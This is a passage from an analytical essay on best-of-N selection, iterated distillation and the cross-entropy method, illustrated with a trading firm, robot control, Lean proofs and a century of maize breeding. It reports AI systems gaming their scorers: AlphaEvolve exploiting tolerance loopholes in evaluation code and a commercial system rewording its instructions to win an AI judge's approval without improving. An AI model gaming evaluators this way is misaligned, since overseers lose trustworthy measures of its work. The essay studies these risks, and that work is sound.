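In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why staying close to the generator can help. They show that maximizing expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the generator is equivalent to maximizing expected score under the worst scoring errors in a certain set. The set allows larger errors on rarer answers, but the limit rises slowly. It covers overrating of up to 6.9β for an answer that the generator writes 1 time in 1,000, and up to 11.5β for one that it writes 1 time in 100,000.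 The guarantee doesn't cover exploits that the scorer overrates by more than the limit.

### Robots with an imperfect simulator

Choosing an action with a mistakenly high score can make a robot collide with something, whereas a chatbot that makes this mistake usually just gives a bad answer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the study that tried soft selection on robot control models, examined this problem in simulation on 60 tasks with safety rules, such as keeping away from people's hands. At each decision, the control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence, and the robot carried out the one with the highest combined score for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the second simulator by misplacing objects or by making the robot arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

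On average, selection still helped. Across all three kinds of error, increasing N from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With an accurate simulator, the same increase brought safe completion to 49.8 percent and violations to 4.5 percent. The errors therefore removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

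Some tasks went much worse. In one banana-placing task, violations rose from 40 percent with 5 candidates to 80 percent with 50. On a group of difficult tasks near people, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75. The researchers picked these examples because they showed the effect clearly, so the examples do not indicate how common it is.

They also examined a rule that considers only candidates the simulator predicts to be safe. Among the same recorded decisions, it chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. A filter based on the simulator's predictions cannot remove these choices, because the simulator predicts no violation. Similarly, the trading firm cannot filter out trades based on a cost that is hidden from it.

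With 75 candidates and an arm that responded too weakly, the best setting for soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. It helped by a similar amount when the arm responded too strongly, but raised safe completion by about 1 percentage point when objects were misplaced. The researchers compared settings on the same tasks they used to report the results, so a designer who had to choose the setting in advance might gain less.

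### Loopholes in discovery systems

Some systems repeatedly revise their best candidates, score the new versions and continue from the winners, which gives them many chances to find a flaw in the scoring. Mizuta's search for profitable trades arrived at market manipulation in this way. Wahi reports a smaller case, in which a commercial system revised its own written instructions. One revision raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. It had adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system was no better at its job of identifying defects.

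AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator to decide which ones to keep. The mathematician Terence Tao, who used it with colleagues on dozens of problems in 2025, described it as very good at finding loopholes in their scoring code. One geometry problem required certain distances between points to be equal, and the code accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the differences between the distances were too small for the code to detect. The mathematicians had to work hard to write evaluators without such loopholes, for example by replacing rounded numbers with exact arithmetic.

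These loopholes were easy to repair because the mathematicians could see that the winning answers were absurd. But a strategy that depends on a flaw in a profit forecast may look like any other successful strategy until the firm trades on it.

### Proof checking

Formal proof checking nearly removes the problem. A proof assistant such as Lean requires every step of a proof to be written in a precise language and accepts the proof only if each step follows from its rules. Thomas and Kwa mention formal proofs as a case where very good outputs can be easy to evaluate, since a brilliant proof is no harder to check than a dull one of the same length.

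Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 is a valid proof. The best of 1,000 attempts is then valid 63 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic that gave the firm's chance of choosing an exploit. With 5,000 attempts the figure is 99.3 percent. Selection still makes some outputs about 1,000 times as likely, but here they are valid proofs rather than exploits. Yano and colleagues show that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the batch grows if the selector is exact, but much more slowly, if at all, if the scorer is imperfect.

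The checker has to be very accurate because valid proofs are rare. If 1 attempt in 1,000 is valid and the checker wrongly accepts 1 invalid attempt in 1,000, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. Lowering its error rate to 1 in a billion would reduce that share to about one in a million. For a harder theorem, where only 1 attempt in a million is valid, the lower error rate would still make about 1 accepted proof in 1,000 wrong. A false statement has no valid proofs, so every proof of it that the checker accepted would be wrong.

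The most common remaining error is probably in the statement, not the proof. A person may mistranslate a conjecture into the formal language, for instance by including a condition that nothing can satisfy. The mistranslated statement is then easy to prove, and the search will find that proof long before it proves the real conjecture. People can guard against this by reading the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

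The trading firm can use exact checking for only part of its problem. It could require a proof that a strategy never borrows more than a fixed amount, and that limit would hold however many candidates the firm compared to find the best one. But the firm could not prove that a strategy will make money or never start a crash, because both depend on how other people trade. To judge profit and crash risk, it still has to rely on a score that can be wrong.

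## What happens when selected outputs reshape the generator

So far the firm has traded using its winning strategy, discarded the others and left its model unchanged. It could also retrain the model on the strategies that scored best. The model would then imitate past winners instead of past practice as a whole, and the candidates in the next round of selection would generally score higher.

### The cross-entropy method

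A standard optimization procedure called the cross-entropy method works this way. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) explain it in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, and the slides *The Cross-Entropy Method for Mathematical Programming* set out its steps:

1. Choose a type of probability distribution from which to draw candidates, such as a normal distribution, and give it starting values.
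2. Draw a batch of candidates and score each one.
3. Keep the best-scoring candidates, known as the elite samples.
4. Refit the distribution to the elite. For a normal distribution, this means adopting the elite's mean and standard deviation.
5. Draw a new batch from the refitted distribution and repeat.

The third step is top-quantile selection. A quantilizer would pick one of the elite at random and stop, whereas the cross-entropy method builds a new generator from all of them. No step selects the single best candidate, yet the procedure is a general-purpose optimizer. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) derives a version of it from gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the search's parameters in the direction that raises a rescaled score fastest. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the cross-entropy method's use in robot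 planning, where it refits the generator to the action sequences with the highest predicted returns.

### Ten rounds of selection

Suppose the profits of the firm's strategies follow a normal distribution and the firm keeps the top 10 percent of each batch. The strategies it keeps average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The firm retrains its model to produce strategies around that higher average, with as much variety as before, so the next round adds another 1.75. After ten rounds, the average strategy is about 17.5 standard deviations above the original mean. With batches of 1,000, this takes 10,000 draws. A single best-of-N would need about 10⁶⁸ draws from the original model to find one strategy that good.

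Selection alone would not have gone nearly as far. If the firm took the top 10 percent of the original outputs, then the top 10 percent of those, and so on ten times, it would keep the best 1 in 10 billion, which average only 6.5 standard deviations above the mean. The rest of the gain comes from retraining, because each retrained model writes new strategies that vary around the previous winners, and the next round selects from those.

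Without fresh variation, retraining can even do worse than repeated selection. The basic method refits the spread as well as the mean, and because the top 10 percent of a normal distribution vary less than the whole, the spread shrinks to 41 percent of its previous value each round. The average stalls at about 3 original standard deviations above the original mean, slightly below what a single best-of-1,000 selection achieves. Users of the method therefore often add variation back.

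| What the firm does after each round | Average after ten rounds, in original standard deviations | Largest increase in any output's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Selects again from the same outputs | 6.5 | 10¹⁰ |
| Refits the mean and the spread | 3.0 | about 600,000 |
| Refits the mean and restores the spread | 17.5 | no limit |

The last row has no limit because the new distribution extends further into the upper tail than the old one. After one round, a strategy 10 standard deviations above the original mean is already about 9 million times as likely as before. If the retrained model can write a strategy that the original could not, the original probability was zero, and no multiple of it equals the new one. An audit of the original model then gives no guarantee about the retrained one.

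Even a model that only imitates its training data can quickly go from producing harmful strategies rarely to producing them often. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the firm's strategies is harmful, and the harmful ones always score highest. A batch of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of containing one. If it does, that strategy is among the 100 the firm keeps, and a model that imitates those 100 faithfully will produce harmful strategies 1 percent of the time. The next batch then contains about ten, which make up 10 percent of the new training set. The batch after that contains about 100, enough to fill the training set.

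### When high scores are partly luck

Suppose the firm scores each strategy by what it earned last month. A strategy's earnings vary from month to month, so some of the winners were lucky. In *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) proved that when scores are noisy in this way, the cross-entropy method does not maximize the expected score. If it keeps the top 10 percent, it favors the option with the highest 90th-percentile score. They also proposed a variant, Proportional CE, that does maximize the expected score.

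Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, had already proved a similar result for an infinite population with no new variants. Let wᵢ be option i's share of the population, θ the fraction kept, and Gᵢ(c) the probability that option i scores above the cutoff c. Its share in the next round is

wᵢ × Gᵢ(c)/θ.

An option therefore becomes more common only if its score beats the cutoff more than a fraction θ of the time. As such options spread, the cutoff rises, and fewer options beat it often enough. Eventually, the option whose scores have the highest (1 − θ) quantile takes over.

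Goschin and colleagues illustrate this with a dice game. A player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the points, but loses everything on a four. Stopping at 17 or 18 gives the highest average, about 7 points. Keeping the top half of players in each round favors a target of 11, which has the highest median. Keeping the top 10 percent favors a target of 42, which scores nothing in about 90 percent of games and averages only 4.4 points. In simulations, keeping the top 10 percent settled on the predicted target only with populations of more than 1,000.

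Repeatedly comparing two players and keeping the winner may never settle on one player. A player with a target of 16 beats one with a target of 10 in 53.5 percent of comparisons, 10 beats 22 in 54.8 percent, and 22 beats 16 in 50.4 percent, so the three can keep replacing one another.

The firm could train itself into losses this way. Suppose one strategy earns a steady 2 percent a month, while another gains 10 percent one month in eight and loses 5 percent in the other seven. The second loses about 3 percent a month on average. But if the firm keeps the top 10 percent of results each month, the second strategy's wins are nearly always kept, and its share of the model's output grows by a quarter every round. Starting from 1 percent, it reaches 100 percent in about twenty rounds. Checking the scorer's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it has recorded every profit correctly.

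### A century of selected maize

Plant breeders have run a physical version of this procedure for more than a hundred years. In 1896, C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, starting from a single variety, Burr's White. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the results for four lines, selected for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. For most of the experiment, the breeders analyzed the ears in each generation and kept about one in five.

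Burr's White contained about 4.7 percent oil, and by generation 100 the high-oil line averaged 22.4 percent. After 61 generations, the gap between the high-oil and low-oil lines was already 34 times the original population's standard error, and the gap between the high-protein and low-protein lines was 19 times. Both pairs of lines had moved beyond anything found in unselected maize.

The high-oil line progressed more slowly than the idealized example because offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage. The best fifth of a normal population averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the line at first gained only about 0.5 of the original standard error per generation. Its gains declined slowly, from 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation in the first nine generations to 0.16 points between generations 59 and 100.

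Dudley favors the explanation that many genes affect oil and that the versions that raise it were uncommon at the start. A 1977 estimate put the number of genes that differ between the two oil lines at about 54, with the high-oil version making up a quarter of the copies in Burr's White. A plant has two copies of each gene, so if the genes were independent, about one plant in 10⁶⁵ would have had the high-oil version in all 108 places. Selection could approach that combination gradually because each generation recombined the genes of the plants selected from the previous one. Researchers disagree about how much of the change also came from new mutations and interactions between genes.

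Selection reached a limit in the low lines, which made no progress after generation 76. The low-oil line had little oil left to lose, since it contained only about 1 percent by 1949, according to *Illinois chemical strains* in the Maize News Letter.

The experiment also shows that selection can change a trait nobody is selecting for. Between generations 65 and 100, starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 percent in the high-oil line and, over nearly the same period, from 32.7 to 23.4 percent in the high-protein line. The breeders had not selected against starch, but kernels with more oil or protein tend to have less of it. Similarly, a trading firm that keeps retraining on profit could make its strategies steadily more dangerous to the market if more profitable strategies tend to be more dangerous.

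### Language models trained on their own best answers

Developers of language models use similar loops. In the simplest, which Dai and Du call rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each question, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the model on the rest. If every answer to a question is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. It can therefore get better at such questions only if what it learns from easier ones carries over.

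A developer can also train a model to reproduce the results of best-of-N, so that a single draw is as good as the best of many. One reason to do this is speed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live voice system that could not use best-of-N because it would have had to generate every candidate reply in full before speaking. The developers took the model's lowest-scoring replies in real conversations, had the model write alternatives, and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring one.

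*BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper, derives the exact output probabilities of best-of-N and uses them as a training target. It also explains how repeating the training compounds the effect. If a model that reproduces best-of-N perfectly becomes the generator for the next round, taking the best of N from that model is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original. After M rounds, the equivalent number of draws is Nᴹ. Ten rounds of best-of-2, the mildest possible filter, are equivalent to best-of-1,024, and twenty rounds are equivalent to more than a million draws.

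In text summarization experiments, a single distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped raising the reward model's score. Repeated distillation of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising it and moved the model steadily away from the original. Google DeepMind used a version of the repeated method to train several public models, including Gemma 1.1.

The score can rise while quality falls, as it did for best-of-N. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that best-of-N has no fixed target, so more draws move its outputs further from the original model. Repeated distillation increases the equivalent number of draws exponentially. In the earlier example, where 1 candidate in 1,000 exploited a flaw in the scorer, true value peaked at around 50 draws. With perfect distillation of best-of-2, the firm would pass that peak after about six rounds. After nine, the average output would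 be worse than a random draw from the original model, and after twelve, about 98 percent of single draws would be exploits.

Imperfect training could slow this down. Dai and Du report that reinforcement learning reduces the diversity of a model's answers, which leaves less variety to select from in later rounds, like the shrinking spread in the cross-entropy example. Relying on this for safety would be risky because developers have good reasons to restore diversity.

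*BOND* also shows that best-of-N produces the same distribution of outputs as a model trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a reward based on an output's rank, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty has weight 1/(N − 1), so more draws correspond to a weaker penalty. An imitator with a filter and a model trained this way can therefore behave identically, even though selection happens during use in the first and during training in the second.

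### Whether the goal is still in the filter

According to the swap argument, the goal is in the selection criterion because changing the criterion redirects the system. After retraining, changing the criterion redirects the system much less. Suppose a saboteur reverses the profit scorer after the ten rounds in the example, so that the filter picks the worst of 1,000 strategies. The chosen strategy still averages 14.3 standard deviations above the original mean, whereas the same sabotage before retraining would have put it 3.2 below. If the firm removes the filter and trades on single draws, its strategies still average 17.5 standard deviations above the original mean.

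According to Dai and Du, a system that selects outputs while in use can adopt a new scorer immediately, but a developer who has trained the old scorer's preferences into the model has to retrain it.

A scorer that the firm has deleted cannot be the part of the present system that has the goal. A defender of the swap argument could correctly answer that the direction came from the criterion, but that is a fact about the system's history.

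A more promising defense is that the retrained model has only habits left by selection, not a goal. The high-oil maize fits this description. Its seed produces oily kernels whether or not anyone analyzes the ears, but the plants do not try to become oilier, and they would not change if farmers began to earn more from starch. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on nested optimization, quotes a similar view from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers.

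The firm's retrained model may be like the maize. If so, it would keep writing its usual strategies even if a new fee made them unprofitable, and would fail the causal test of agency. The loop of drawing, scoring and retraining could still pass, as training processes do in the analysis by Kenton and colleagues, which would make the loop the agent and the model its product.

However, selection can also produce something that pursues its own goals. The essay describes a slow outer process, such as natural selection or bankruptcy, that shapes a faster inner one. Evolution built human brains but plays no part in their moment-to-moment decisions, and people plan for aims only indirectly related to reproduction. Similarly, retraining on profitable strategies might teach the firm's model to forecast profits and compare several plans before writing one down. The model would then contain a goal, which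 might not be the scorer's. For example, the model could favor whatever kind of trade the scorer used to overrate.

The earlier check with a batch of one can help reveal this if the firm also tells the model about the new fee. A model that plans for profit should then start writing strategies that remain profitable under the fee. If the model ignores the fee, it is more likely to be repeating habits, though it might have misunderstood the fee.

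Some training methods deliberately divide the work between the generator and the filter. Dai and Du describe one that trains the generator for use with best-of-N. Because only the best of N answers counts, the generator learns to mix its strongest answers with more varied ones that might turn out better. Its typical answer may be no better than before, so someone testing single answers could miss how well it had adapted to the filter.

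### Repeated choices with a fixed generator

Risk also accumulates when the firm never retrains its model, but usually much more slowly. Suppose the firm makes five selections, each time picking at random from the top 10 percent, and the harmful strategies always score highest. The chance of harm is then 0.01 percent per selection, and at most 0.05 percent over all five. In general, the total risk over T independent selections is at most T × p(H)/q, where p(H) is the model's rate of harm before selection and q is the fraction the firm picks from.

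A plan spread over several selections is more dangerous because the increases in probability multiply. If each selection keeps the top fraction q of outputs, T selections can make the plan up to (1/q)ᵀ times more likely. Suppose a trader could corner the market in a rare metal with five purchases in a row, and the model proposes a suitable purchase 10 percent of the time at each step. By chance, all five would occur 1 time in 100,000. If the scorer ranks each purchase highest because of the ones before it, selecting from the top 10 percent each time makes the sequence certain without any change to the model.

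Retraining can produce the same increase for a single strategy. Each time the model learns to reproduce exactly the top 10 percent of its possible outputs, the harmful share of what it writes grows tenfold.

| Over five rounds with q = 10% | Probability without selection | Worst case with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed generator, harm from any one strategy | 1 in 100,000 per draw | 0.05% in total |
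| Fixed generator, harm from a five-step plan | 1 in 100,000 per sequence | 100% |
| Retrained generator, harm from any one strategy | 1 in 100,000 per draw at the start | 100% by the fifth round |

The last two cases reach the same figure but need different remedies. With a fixed generator, the firm can switch off the filter, and the chance that a new five-step sequence corners the market returns to 1 in 100,000. Switching off the filter does not help with the retrained model, because every strategy it writes is now harmful. The firm would have to restore an earlier version or train the model to stop writing harmful strategies.

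A developer can keep a bound across rounds by tying the training to the original model. Dai and Du describe a method called WIND, whose end point is a model that gives each output its original probability times e^(w/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here w is the share of the model's own outputs that the output matches or beats, and λ sets how close the model stays to the original. Since w is at most 1, no output can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was in the original model. With λ at 0.2, that limit is about 148 however many rounds the training takes, provided the trained model matches its target accurately even for very rare outputs.
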